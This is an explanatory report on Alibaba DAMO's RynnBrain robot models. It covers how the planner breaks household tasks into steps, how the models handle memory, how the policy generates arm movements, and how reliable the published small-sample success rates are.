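|---|---|
| Open the door | A hand is empty, the handle is within reach, and the door has room to swing |
| Pick up the milk | The door is open far enough, a hand is empty, the carton is visible, and nothing blocks the way to it |
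| Place the milk on the table | The hand is holding the carton, and the table has a free area within reach |
| Close the door | A hand is empty, and nothing is sticking out of the fridge |

One way to find these conditions is to work backwards from the goal. To put the milk on the table, the robot has to be holding it. To pick it up, the robot needs a free hand and a clear path, and the path is clear only when the door is open.

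Any of the conditions can add steps. If a juice carton is in front of the milk, the robot has to pick up the juice and put it down somewhere else before it can pick up the milk. A robot with one arm also has to put the milk down before closing the door, unless it can push the door shut with another part of its body.

DAMO's fridge example works only if the door stays open on its own, a condition DAMO doesn't state. The left arm opens the fridge and then picks up the drink, so it has to release the handle in between. If the door swings shut, the robot needs to open it further or hold it with its other arm. The example also leaves the fridge open at the end, which is reasonable because the instruction doesn't include closing it.

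The milk task also shows why it helps to plan one step at a time. The carton is out of the camera's view until the door opens. The planner could write "pick up the milk" before then, but it needs a new image to give coordinates for the box and the affordance point.

Traditional planning software stores conditions like those in the table and searches for a series of actions that satisfies them all. RynnBrain-Plan has no separate list of conditions to check. It predicts the next step as a sentence, based on the instruction, the images and the earlier steps. It will normally put opening the fridge before reaching for the milk because its training examples follow that order, but the method doesn't guarantee it. If the carton slips out of the gripper and the images don't show it, the planner might still go on to placing the carton on the table.

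Some newer systems handle mistakes more explicitly. The download page for *Embodied R1.5 8B SFT*, an open robotics model, describes a loop in which a single model plans a step, locates the objects and then corrects errors.

### What DAMO trained the planner on

Each planning example in RynnBrain's main training contains images leading up to the current moment, a general instruction such as "Please help me tidy up the sink", and the correct next step with its coordinates. According to Dang and colleagues, an in-house model split long tasks into steps, and human annotators checked the results. The recordings came from two public collections of robot data, AgiBot World Alpha and Open X-Embodiment, and DAMO added boxes and points to randomly chosen frames.

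DAMO then trained RynnBrain-Plan further on a small set of its own recordings, arranged as dialogues so that the model's input also included the earlier steps. Dang and colleagues write that a few hundred examples were enough. For the planning test described below, they collected 100 expert demonstrations for each of three tasks, and these 300 are probably the same few hundred. That is far fewer than the 160,000 planning examples in the main training, but the demonstrations covered the same tasks as the test.

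In July, Li and colleagues kept the same format and added Galaxea, another collection of robot recordings. Galaxea had labels for the individual steps but no overall instruction, so DAMO had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one from the list of steps. This is an easy way to get more data, but the instructions may be unusually tidy because Gemini had the full list of steps when it wrote them. A person who asks a robot to clean up the kitchen may not have thought about the steps at all.

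### Sorting fruit with a human hand

DAMO's Object Classification task is the measured test closest to the fruit video. In the easy version, the robot must arrange objects in rows by type. In the medium version, the rows must be on either side of a mug, and in the hard version, the robot must also leave alone the fruit in a bowl.

The person with the handheld gripper carried out RynnBrain-Plan's steps, and Dang and colleagues treated this person as a fully reliable controller. They ran each setting five times, and trained annotators scored task progress, the share of subtasks completed by the end. The table shows the average scores in per cent for the standard planner, which had access to its earlier steps.

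| Task | 8B: easy / medium / hard | 30B-A3B: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Object Classification (fruit) | 100 / 100 / 75 | 85 / 91 / 62 |
| Desk Organization | 100 / 41 / 55 | 84 / 92 / 75 |
| Distribute Tableware | 92 / 61 / 78 | 95 / 62 / 75 |
| Table Bussing (no demonstrations) | 100 / 71 / 30 | 100 / 90 / 100 |

The 8B model scored 100 on the easy and medium versions of the fruit task, completing every subtask in all five runs of each. On the hard version, which involves a bowl, its average fell to 75 over five runs. At most three of those runs can have been perfect, because four would already give an average of at least 80. Its success rate on the hard version was therefore at most 60%, even though a person did all the gripping.

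It is also unclear how the annotators scored a forbidden move. A planner that told the person to take an orange from the bowl would break the instruction but could still complete every other subtask. Unless leaving the bowl alone counted as a subtask, the score might not reflect the mistake that the hard version was designed to test for.

The 8B model beat the 30B model at all three levels of fruit sorting. Dang and colleagues nevertheless write that the 30B model "consistently achieves superior task progress" on the three tasks with demonstrations. That may be fair in comparison with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, but it isn't true in comparison with DAMO's own 8B planner. Across the nine settings with demonstrations, the 8B model led in five and the 30B model in four, though the 30B model had a slightly higher average, 80 to 78.

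Part of the reason may be that the 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the 8B model. With only five runs, the difference could also be due to chance. A single run that reached 35% instead of 100% would account for the 13-point gap on the hard fruit task. This evidence alone isn't enough to justify choosing the 8B model for sorting fruit, but there is no sign that the 30B model is better at it.

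The difficulty levels are not very reliable either. For Desk Organization, the medium and hard instructions are identical in the technical report. Dang and colleagues state that both the scene and the instruction became more complex at each level, so either the hard task differed only in what was on the desk, or the report has the wrong text for one of the instructions. The 8B model scored higher on the hard desk task than on the medium one. Both models also scored higher on the hard tableware task than on the medium one, although it had four people to serve instead of three.

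Using a person also made the test easier in two ways. A person given a point slightly to one side of an orange will still pick up the orange, so small errors in the coordinates probably didn't affect the result. A reliable person also rarely drops anything, so the planner had little need to detect and repeat failed steps, which a robot's planner has to do constantly.

Even so, the results make the planning in the fruit video quite believable. Putting fruit in a basket should be easier than any version of Object Classification, because the order doesn't matter, every piece goes to the same place, and there are no gaps to judge. The planner mainly has to alternate between picking up and placing fruit until none is left outside the basket.

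### Comparison with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL

DAMO ran the same tests with Gemini 3 Pro and the 30B version of Qwen3-VL. According to Dang and colleagues, the 30B RynnBrain-Plan beat both in every setting except the medium tableware task, including all three levels of fruit sorting. On the hard desk task, RynnBrain-Plan scored 75, while the other two models made almost no progress.

The comparison was uneven. RynnBrain-Plan had 100 demonstrations for each of the fruit, desk and tableware tasks, while the technical report doesn't mention any for the rival models or specify whether they had access to their earlier steps. That access could matter a great deal, because a version of the 30B planner that DAMO trained without dialogue history also scored 0 on the hard desk task.

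The unusual answer format may have been another handicap, as it seems to have been for some models in DAMO's object-finding tests. But the format can't explain everything, because Gemini reached about 60% on the hard version of Table Bussing, so it could evidently produce steps the person could follow.

A fairer comparison would give Qwen3-VL the same demonstrations and dialogue history. DAMO did something similar for its policy, training a plain Qwen3-VL in the same way as RynnBrain-VLA, but not for the planner. RynnBrain trained on a few hundred demonstrations planned much better than Qwen3-VL without them, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from RynnBrain and how much from the demonstrations, which another developer could collect in a few days.

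### Clearing a table without demonstrations

Table Bussing is the best evidence that RynnBrain-Plan can do more than repeat its demonstrations. The whole instruction was "Bus the table" (clear it), and DAMO had not included this task in the planner's final training. The easy version had two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder. The medium version added a second plate and two cups, and the hard version also added a piece of rubbish and a bin.

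The 30B model scored 100, 90 and 100. The 8B model fell to 30 on the hard version, which shows a real difference between the two sizes. At least four of its five runs must have gone worse than the larger model's, so a single unlucky run can't explain the 70-point gap. Dang and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL scored below 10% on this version, well behind Gemini.

The lack of demonstrations makes this a fairer comparison with the other models, but the task wasn't entirely new to RynnBrain-Plan. The desk demonstrations had already taught it to put pens in a holder and clear away rubbish, and it had handled cups in the tableware task. It still had to work out what clearing this table involved and combine familiar actions in a new order. That is useful in a kitchen, where few people would list every object they want moved. But the milk task would require more than this, since none of the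 four tests had a door to open or an object hidden behind one.

### Planning after the July update

The evaluation by Li and colleagues doesn't include the human-executed test, so there are no comparable planning scores for RynnBrain 1.1. Outsiders could repeat the February test without a robot, because a person could move the fruit by hand and *RynnBrain Nav 8B*, DAMO's download page for the navigation model, lists both sizes of RynnBrain-Plan.

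The July report also suggests a different division of work between planner and policy. In February, the policy received one step at a time, with coordinates. Li and colleagues' example input for the new policy is a single plain-language instruction to pour wine into a glass and then put the glass on the table. They count five subtasks in their wine-pouring trials and don't describe a separate planner for them. For a job like that, the policy apparently has to keep the steps in order itself, with no written plan to show which step it was attempting when something went wrong.

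## Memory: what the robot has to remember

How much a household robot has to remember depends mostly on how much of its earlier work it can still see. A robot clearing oranges off a table can see its progress by looking at the table, but one that has just shut a fridge door has to remember whether the milk is inside, because the closed fridge looks the same either way.

In discussions of RynnBrain, "memory" can mean three different things:

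| Kind of memory | What it holds | When it is lost | In RynnBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame memory | Earlier camera images that are still in the model's input | When the software drops the images or clears the input | Yes, every base model accepts video |
| Step record | The planner's earlier sentences, also still in the input | When the dialogue ends | Yes, in RynnBrain-Plan |
| Lasting store | Facts saved outside the model, for example on a disk | When someone deletes them | DAMO describes none |

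When the robot is switched off, RynnBrain loses the images and steps from its task, because they are held only in its input and running the model doesn't change its weights. A developer could add a crude form of lasting memory by saving both to disk and loading them again later.

### What the filmed tasks need

Putting fruit into a basket needs very little memory, because the current image shows which fruit is still outside the basket and whether the gripper is holding any. A planner that kept only the instruction between steps could still finish the task.

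One account of the orange video mentions counting, which can make the job harder. If the robot counts the oranges on the table before it starts, one image is enough. But if it has to put exactly five of nine oranges into a deep basket, the upper oranges soon hide the lower ones, and the camera can no longer confirm the total. A step record showing five placements would help, provided all five oranges landed in the basket.

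Memory could shorten the search for the milk. If the robot looked inside the fridge a minute ago, frame memory could supply the right shelf, but if it looked yesterday, it would need a lasting memory store. The task doesn't strictly need memory at the start, because a robot with neither can open the door and look.

The end of the task is harder. Suppose the robot puts the carton down outside the camera's view and closes the fridge. The camera image now looks the same as it did at the beginning. Without some record of its earlier steps, the robot might open the fridge again and look for a second carton.

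DAMO's hard fruit-sorting test, described in the previous section, adds the instruction "Don't move the fruits in the bowl." As long as nothing enters or leaves the bowl, the current image shows which fruit to leave alone. But if a loose apple falls into the bowl, the robot has to take that apple out and leave the others, and only the start of the scene shows which fruits were already there. Frame memory would let the robot identify them if the first image were still in the input. A step record might not, since it contains the steps the planner chose and not the apple's fall.

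### How RynnBrain looks back

RynnBrain's main form of memory, which DAMO calls "spatio-temporal memory", is frame memory rather than a separate component. The software takes frames from a video at even intervals, and the model converts each one into tokens and attaches a marker for its place in the order. The model treats a single photograph as a video with one frame. All the frames are in the input together, so the model can relate an orange in the latest image to a hand that passed in front of it earlier. Its answers can include a frame number as well as a point, such as frame 40 and (500, 600).

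For their video tests, Dang and colleagues took two frames per second, up to a maximum of 512. The limit is therefore

512 ÷ 2 = 256 seconds,

or 4 minutes and 16 seconds. For a longer video, they spread the same 512 frames over the whole length, so the gaps grow. Frame numbers also stop matching the clock in a simple way, as the last column shows (counting from frame 0).

| Length of video | Gap between frames | Moment shown in frame 40 |
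|---|---|---|
| 4 min 16 s | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| 10 min | 1.2 s | 47 s |
| 1 hour | 7.0 s | 4 min 41 s |

With an hour of video, the model's frames could be so far apart that a fast robot picks up an orange and drops it in the basket between two of them. The model would receive one frame with the orange on the table and the next without it, but none showing where it went.

Longer memory also means less detail, because all the frames share DAMO's pixel limit for a video. A 30-second clip with 60 frames can have about 864 by 486 pixels per frame, roughly three times the width and height available in a 512-frame clip. When training the reasoning and navigation models, Dang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 frames, about 17 minutes at the same rate. But they capped the whole input at 16,384 tokens, which would leave at most eight tokens per frame for a video that long. A developer could change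 DAMO's settings, for example by taking one frame every five seconds, but would still have to trade length against detail.

A less obvious weakness is that, in training examples for locating objects, DAMO chose the frame in which the object was most clearly visible as the correct one. That makes sense for a milk carton that is now half hidden behind the juice. But if someone has since moved the milk from the top shelf to the door, the clearest view may show the old place. A robot fetching the milk needs the most recent sighting, even if it is a poor one. DAMO's published scores don't separate objects that moved between sightings from those that didn't, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

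The scores for finding objects in RynnBrain-Bench are evidence of frame memory, since a model gets no credit for the right box in the wrong frame. The benchmark has 577,998 frames in 3,616 clips, about 160 per clip. If those frames were sampled at two per second, the average clip lasted about 80 seconds, which limits how far back the scores can test memory. That is long enough for a robot to look around a kitchen and return to something it saw, but much shorter than an afternoon of housework.

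### The planner without its history

RynnBrain-Plan adds a record of earlier steps through the dialogue format used in its final training. Each turn contains new images and the next step, and Dang and colleagues call the history of earlier turns "an explicit memory buffer". They attached coordinates only to the last image of each turn, so the planner can use earlier turns to decide what to do next and the newest image to decide where to do it.

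To find out how much the dialogues contribute, Dang and colleagues trained another version of the planner on single turns only. They tested it on the same four tasks, again with a person carrying out the steps. The table shows average task progress in per cent.

| Task | 8B, single turns: easy / medium / hard | 30B-A3B, single turns: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Object Classification (fruit) | 72 / 20 / 0 | 75 / 30 / 0 |
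| Desk Organization | 60 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 10 / 0 |
| Distribute Tableware | 34 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 / 0 |
| Table Bussing (no demonstrations) | 90 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 0 / 0 |

The 8B planner trained on dialogues had scored 100, 100 and 75 on the fruit tasks, so the loss is severe. A larger model didn't make up for it.

The easy column fits the idea that a robot needs history when the scene doesn't show its progress. In the easy version of Table Bussing, a pen in the holder has clearly been put away, and the planners did nearly as well without dialogue training. In Distribute Tableware, the robot may have already placed a fork lying near someone's seat, or may still have to move it, and scores fell by more than half without that training. Sorting fruit into rows falls in between, since a full row is easy to recognise but the first apple in a row looks like any other apple on the table.

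The zeros are harder to explain by a lack of memory. Thirteen of the sixteen results on the medium and hard versions are exactly 0, meaning the robot completed no subtasks in any of five runs. The first step requires no history, so a planner that lacked only memory should still put at least one apple in the right place.

It may have done so and then moved the same apple again. Task progress depends on which subtasks are complete at the end, so a planner that keeps undoing its own work could finish with none complete. Alternatively, training on single turns may have made the planner worse at following complicated instructions in general. Dang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing history, but they don't state whether both planners learned from the same demonstrations, or how many earlier images the single-turn planner received during the test. If it received the earlier images and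 still failed, then frame memory alone wasn't enough and the written steps made the difference. If it received only the current image, the result doesn't separate the effect of the earlier images from that of the written steps.

A cleaner experiment would take the trained dialogue planner and delete the earlier turns only during testing. The results are good evidence that RynnBrain-Plan needs dialogue training for jobs with many steps, but weaker evidence about how much of the benefit comes from remembering.

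Each run was one job done in one continuous session, with the whole record in the planner's input. DAMO didn't restart the planner halfway through or bring it back to the same table the next day, so the demonstrations provide no evidence of long-term memory.

The record was also unusually accurate, because a person carried out the steps. With a robot arm, the record could list an orange as placed in the basket when it had rolled under the table. The planner may catch the mistake if the next image shows the orange or an empty basket. But if the basket already holds several oranges and the lost one is out of sight, the planner has only the false record to rely on.

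The policy has less information about the past. In February, its input included one image from the start of the task, probably to give the planner's coordinates a picture to refer to. Li and colleagues' example input for the July policy contains only the current camera views and the robot's state. That may be enough for some long tasks. In one of their trials, the robot has to sprinkle petals from a container until it is empty, and the current image shows its progress. The closed fridge would be harder for this design, especially if no planner records the steps.

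### A direct test of recall

Among the tests in the February technical report, QAEgo4D comes closest to measuring memory in isolation. The model watches a video filmed from a person's point of view and answers questions about what happened in it. Dang and colleagues illustrate this kind of question with a steel container. When asked where the person put it and where it came from, RynnBrain answers that it is on the table and came from the cabinet below. A kitchen robot would need to know the same things about a milk carton.

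RynnBrain 8B scored 43.9 on QAEgo4D, and its base model, Qwen3-VL, scored 44.0. The table compares these results with those on EgoTaskQA, a multiple-choice test about actions in first-person video.

| Model | QAEgo4D | EgoTaskQA |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 8B | 43.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| RynnBrain 30B-A3B | 47.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 47.3 | 64.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 46.9 | 55.7 |
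| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.1 | 68.4 |

DAMO's training raised the EgoTaskQA scores by about 15 points at both model sizes and left the QAEgo4D scores where they were. The training mixture included data from both projects, so a lack of relevant examples isn't an obvious explanation. The answer format may partly explain the difference. EgoTaskQA offers five options, whereas on QAEgo4D the model writes its own answer and another model grades it from 0 to 5. If the published score is the average grade converted to a scale of 100, 43.9 means about 2.2 out of 5.

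Other models also do poorly on this test. RynnBrain beat Gemini 3 Pro, and its 30B model's score of 47.3 was the best in DAMO's tables, level with Qwen3-VL. But Alibaba presented memory as one of RynnBrain's main advances, and the extra training added nothing on this test. RynnBrain's gain over Qwen3-VL seems to be narrower. It is much better at giving the frame and coordinates of something it has seen.

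Li and colleagues kept QAEgo4D in the training data for version 1.1, the July update, but their results tables don't include a QAEgo4D score for that version.

### The interrupted task

The launch publicity claimed that a robot interrupted during task A to do task B can resume task A afterwards, which goes further than recall from video.

TMTPost's *Alibaba Unveils Embodied Intelligence Foundation Model RynnBrain, Open-Sources Seven Other Models* (2026) and Huang's *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence* (2026) carried this example on the day of the launch, and Zhang repeated it a day later. All three say, in nearly the same words, that the robot remembers task A's state in time and space. They almost certainly worked from a single press text, presumably DAMO's, so the three reports amount to one claim. Huang made the strongest claims, writing that the robot resumes "seamlessly"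 and that this "long memory" deals with robots' long-standing problem of instant amnesia.

Liu's announcement for Alibaba does not include the claim. Zhang and Huang both cite Zhao Deli, the head of DAMO's embodied intelligence laboratory, on RynnBrain's planning and its understanding of the physical world, but not on interruptions. More importantly, neither of DAMO's two papers reports a test in which anyone interrupts a robot. Each planning trial follows one instruction from start to finish.

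RynnBrain-Plan could quite possibly still return to task A after a short interruption. If the turns from task A stay in the input while the robot does task B, the planner still has everything it had before. But DAMO's planning prompt has room for only one goal at a time, so other software would probably have to set the first instruction aside and bring it back. The planner would also have to handle a dialogue that switches tasks partway through, and DAMO doesn't mention any training examples of that kind.

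Resuming the fruit task correctly after an interruption would be almost no evidence of memory. If someone stopped the robot halfway, had it fetch a cup, and then repeated the instruction to put the fruit in the basket, it could continue without remembering that it had started, because the remaining fruit would still be on the table.

A useful test of memory needs a task whose progress the camera can't see. Someone could tell the robot to take the milk out of the fridge, leave it in another room, close the door and then wipe the table, and interrupt it just before it starts wiping. If the robot remembered what it had done, it would go to the table. Otherwise, it might go back to the fridge. Repeating the trial with a freshly started planner, given only the original instruction, would show how much the memory helped.

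The same problem arises in a more recent demonstration by another Chinese company, Spirit AI. *京企破解机器人“大脑”关键难题* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) describes the company's humanoid robot, Moz1, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Staff told it to clean up a living room, and visitors kept reaching in and moving things. When one visitor threw a ball of paper in front of it, the robot paused, put the paper in a bin, and returned to the sofa to continue collecting toys.

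This is better evidence than DAMO has offered for interruptions, because a member of the public caused the disturbance and a reporter described what the robot did. But throwing away paper is part of cleaning a living room, so the robot never had to leave its original task. The toys were also still scattered around, so the robot could see what remained to be done. The demonstration shows that Moz1 can adapt to a changing scene, which is valuable in a home, but it does not show whether the robot can resume a job from memory. The article does not give the number of attempts, so there is no success rate to compare with DAMO's results.

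### Memory that survives a restart

In DAMO's own papers, lasting memory is still a future addition. In February, Dang and colleagues listed "memory modules" among the likely parts of a future robot system, alongside a "brain" such as RynnBrain. In July, Li and colleagues said they want to combine long-term memory, among other things, with the model in future work. These plans are hard to reconcile with Huang's description of a long memory already in place, unless "long" means a few minutes.

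Other groups are working directly on robot memory. The journalist 邓 (2026) reports in *具身记忆赛道持续升温，长记忆迎来新 SOTA* that the best-paper award at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, went to LT-Mem, a system that lets a robot remember the position of every object when it returns to a place. RynnBrain can point to a carton in a video that is still in its input. A robot with LT-Mem's ability could return to the kitchen with some idea of where the carton was, without anyone replaying the earlier video.

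For the milk task, this would save the robot from searching every shelf. It would also introduce a new kind of failure, because people can move the milk, finish it or buy more while the robot is elsewhere. A saved position is best used as the first place to look. The robot still has to open the door and check, and if the carton isn't there, it has to correct its memory as well as its plan.

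## Movement: how a step becomes arm motion, and how often it succeeds

A planner step such as "Pick up the orange at (500, 600)" leaves nearly all of the movement open, including whether the arm comes in from above or from the side. RynnBrain-VLA, DAMO's policy, produces the movement by setting every joint many times a second until the fingers are around the fruit. In February it picked up the requested object in 23 of 30 attempts, and in July a new version completed longer jobs in 52 of 60.

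### What goes into the policy

The February policy takes as input the planner's step, the starting image, three current camera views and the robot's state, which for an arm usually means the joint angles and the gripper's position.

The planner's coordinates refer to positions in the starting image. If a camera moves or someone nudges the fruit, (500, 600) marks something else in the newer images. Because the policy still receives the starting image, it can identify which orange the planner selected and then find it in the current views. For a twelve-step job, the software would presumably have to replace the starting image at every step, since the first one soon goes out of date.

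Many policies consist of two networks. According to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 has a vision-language model that interprets the scene and a separate network that produces the movement. *π0* (2024), the paper on π0.5's predecessor, describes a compromise between one network and two. It adds an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and the two exchange information as they run.

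RynnBrain-VLA's 2B model processes movements in the same sequence as words and images, without a separate movement network. Dang and colleagues added three small layers that convert the unfinished movement and a time value into the model's internal format, and convert the result back into robot movements.

This design is a simple way to reuse what the model has learned about pointing, but it may not be the best one. π0's developers found that using separate weights for robot states and movements improved performance. DAMO hasn't published a comparison of the two designs for RynnBrain-VLA.

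### From random numbers to a movement

RynnBrain-VLA produces its action chunks by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement through a series of small corrections. *π0* describes the mathematics.

During training, the software takes a recorded chunk of movement, *A*, and generates random noise, *ε*, with the same number of values. It then picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

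*A*(*τ*) = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The model receives the mixture, the value of *τ* and the policy's usual inputs, *o*. It has to predict the velocity *v* that leads from the noise to the movement. The correct answer is *A* − *ε*, so training reduces the average value of

‖*v*(*A*(*τ*), *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖².

(The π0 paper prints the target as *ε* − *A*, but its own rule for producing movements needs the opposite sign.)

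When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in. The policy starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step, *δ*, in the predicted direction:

*A*(*τ* + *δ*) = *A*(*τ*) + *δv*(*A*(*τ*), *o*)

Suppose one number in the chunk should be 4, meaning 4 cm to the right, and its random starting value is −6. The correct velocity is 4 − (−6) = 10. With ten steps of 0.1, each step adds 1, so the value moves from −6 to −5 on the first step and reaches 4 on the tenth. The π0 developers used ten steps. A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers, and the policy corrects all of them together.

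Predicting the movement directly can fail because there is often more than one good movement. If a mug is between the gripper and the orange, some recorded movements may go round it on the left and others on the right. A model trained to minimise its average error could learn the average of the two, which goes straight into the mug. With flow matching, some random starting values lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one.

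The repeated corrections take time, so DAMO copied a shortcut from π0. The sequence puts the instruction and images before the movement, which lets the software process the instruction and images once, save the intermediate results, and recompute only the movement at each correction.

### Recordings from one arm

The teleoperated recordings used to train the February policy all came from one Franka arm and covered only six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. Dang and colleagues labelled each recording with its target object or placement location in the planner's format, but they don't say how many recordings there were. Training ran for 60,000 steps with 32 examples each, or 1.92 million examples in total, many of them presumably repeats.

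DAMO also shrank the images until the shorter side was 384 pixels. A 1,280 by 720 image would become about 683 by 384, and the orange from the earlier example would shrink from 84 pixels wide to 45. That is still plenty for finding an orange, but it leaves less detail for judging the last few millimetres of a grasp.

Three objects is very little variety. By contrast, π0's pretraining data included public collections and 903 million time steps that its developers recorded across seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. DAMO is assuming that RynnBrain already has most of the visual knowledge it needs, so a small set of recordings can teach it to move. The February trials are a reasonable test of this assumption on familiar kinds of task, but they don't show how the policy handles a new object, such as a bunch of grapes, or a new action, such as opening a door.

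### Overlapping chunks in the July version

A policy that finishes carrying out one chunk before predicting the next makes the arm wait between chunks. Starting the next prediction while the arm is still moving can remove the wait, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can produce a movement that is worse than either.

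Their solution, Real-Time Chunking, makes the new chunk begin with the movements from the old chunk that the arm will carry out while the new one is being computed. The policy treats these movements as fixed and fills in the rest, much as image software fills a gap in a photograph. The old chunk's influence fades after the fixed part, so the end of the new chunk depends only on the latest observations.

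Li and colleagues use this method in the July version of RynnBrain-VLA. The policy predicts 32 steps at a time and starts a new prediction every 5 steps. They don't give the duration of a step, but if it matches their 30 Hz control loop, then

32 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.07 seconds and 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17 seconds.

The robot would then have about a second of movement planned at any time and revise it six times a second. The faster 200 Hz loop would send six or seven commands for each predicted step.

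According to Black and colleagues, using more of each chunk keeps the movement consistent but makes the robot slower to react. Policies often use about half. Starting a new chunk after 5 of 32 steps favours quick reactions, which should help if the gripper nudges an orange and it starts to roll.

A prediction also has to finish before the next one is due, or the gap between predictions gets longer. DAMO ran the policy on a single RTX 4090 graphics card and didn't publish its prediction time. For another system, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an average delay of 135 milliseconds with this method on a remote server, and 108 milliseconds with a variant that moves some of the work into training. Both would fit into 0.17 seconds, the first only just. The paper also reports visible pauses when the robot waited for each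 chunk, so a short stop in a robot video may be computing time.

### The February trials

Dang and colleagues counted how often each policy touched the right object first and, in the same trials, how often it picked that object up. The three tasks were picking up bread, picking up a bowl, and picking up a named object from an even mix of two kinds. The arrangement and the target changed for each of the ten attempts at a task.

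The table shows the results for RynnBrain-VLA and for the two policies that DAMO trained for comparison, from π0.5 and a plain Qwen3-VL. (The technical report prints two of RynnBrain-VLA's scores as 8.0, but the overall average shows that they should be 0.8.)

| Policy | Bread | Bowl | Mixed | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 30 (77%) | 59–88% |
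| Qwen3-VL | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| π0.5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 30 (47%) | 30–64% |

The last column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. The ranges are wide. For example, RynnBrain-VLA's true success rate at picking up the right object could be anywhere from about 60% to almost 90%.

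The comparison with Qwen3-VL is the most interesting because it should show what DAMO's own pretraining adds, but the gap is too small to show which policy is better. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five successes about 27% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Reliably distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 77% would take about 120 attempts per policy.

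The evidence that RynnBrain-VLA beats π0.5 is stronger. A gap of nine would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold, but not the stricter 1.7% threshold common when comparing three pairs of policies.

RynnBrain-VLA touched the correct object first in 29 attempts, compared with 17 for π0.5. The evidence for this difference is much stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. However, DAMO had to give π0.5 an unfamiliar kind of instruction, with coordinates and a starting image, so the test may understate how well π0.5 follows ordinary commands.

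The policies also seem to have failed in different ways. π0.5 picked up an object in 20 attempts, but it was the wrong one in six of them. It seems to have picked up the correct object in 14 of the 17 attempts where it touched that object first, a slightly better rate than RynnBrain-VLA's 23 of 29. Qwen3-VL touched the correct object first in all 30 attempts but failed to pick it up in 12. So RynnBrain-VLA outperformed π0.5 by choosing the right object more often, and Qwen3-VL by grasping it more reliably.

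DAMO attributes the better grasping to pretraining on pointing. That is plausible, since locating the grip point more precisely should help, but the difference between 23 of 29 and 18 of 30 could again be chance. The scores also don't distinguish between a gripper that reached the wrong spot and one that reached the right spot and slipped.

### How many attempts are enough?

DAMO's sample size was typical for this field. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Binary Success* that practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to 10 to 60 trials, and researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

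The results for single tasks are especially uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a paper on a simulated robot benchmark, puts the margin of error for ten attempts at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. RynnBrain-VLA's scores of 8, 7 and 8 therefore don't show whether bowls are harder to pick up than bread, or whether the mixed scene was harder than the others.

Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty in a measured success rate only slowly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, recommends about 100 real attempts for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy. Few laboratories will run that many for every comparison, because someone has to reset the table after each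 attempt.

Snyder and colleagues found that scoring partial progress distinguishes between policies faster than counting only complete successes. They also developed a test that lets researchers stop once the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. DAMO could have used such a test in February, adding attempts until the comparison with Qwen3-VL was settled.

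### From picking to a whole job

The February score covers only picking up the object. DAMO also trained the policy to place objects, but it did not publish a success rate for placing. It is also unclear whether RynnBrain-Plan supplied the coordinates in these trials or a person marked them. If a person did, the 77% does not include the planner's pointing errors.

Dang and colleagues give no success rate or number of attempts for the planner and the policy working together, the set-up closest to the launch videos. They show only the picture sequence and call the performance "robust". A success rate for this set-up would have been the most useful number in the technical report.

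The pick rate gives a rough idea of how such a system might do on a longer job. Suppose that the robot has to put eight pieces of fruit in a basket, that each pick succeeds 77% of the time, and that nothing else goes wrong. If the robot has only one attempt at each piece, the chance of getting all eight is

0.77⁸ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%. A viewer who saw the robot pick up one orange would probably expect much better than that. The robot would still move about six of the eight pieces on average, so its task progress would be 77% even though its success rate was 12%.

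Retries make a huge difference. If the robot may try each failed pick once more, and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing twice is 0.23², or about 5%. The chance of getting all eight pieces becomes

(1 − 0.23²)⁸ ≈ 0.65.

With a second retry, it rises to 91%. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the February interval.

| True success rate per pick | Eight pieces, one attempt each | Eight pieces, one retry each |
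|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1% | 23% |
| 77% | 12% | 65% |
| 88% | 36% | 89% |

Thirty attempts are therefore too few to distinguish a robot that nearly always clears the table from one that usually doesn't, even if both have a retry. To clear eight pieces 90% of the time, a robot must succeed on almost 99% of its pick attempts if it can't retry, or about 89% if it can retry each piece once.

These figures slightly understate the chance of success if all the fruit goes into the same basket, because picking up the wrong orange then does no harm. RynnBrain-VLA picked up some object in 24 of 30 attempts, or 80%, which would raise the chance of eight successful pickups in a row to about 17%. But the calculation assumes that every placement succeeds. If 5% of placements failed, the original 12% would fall to about 8%.

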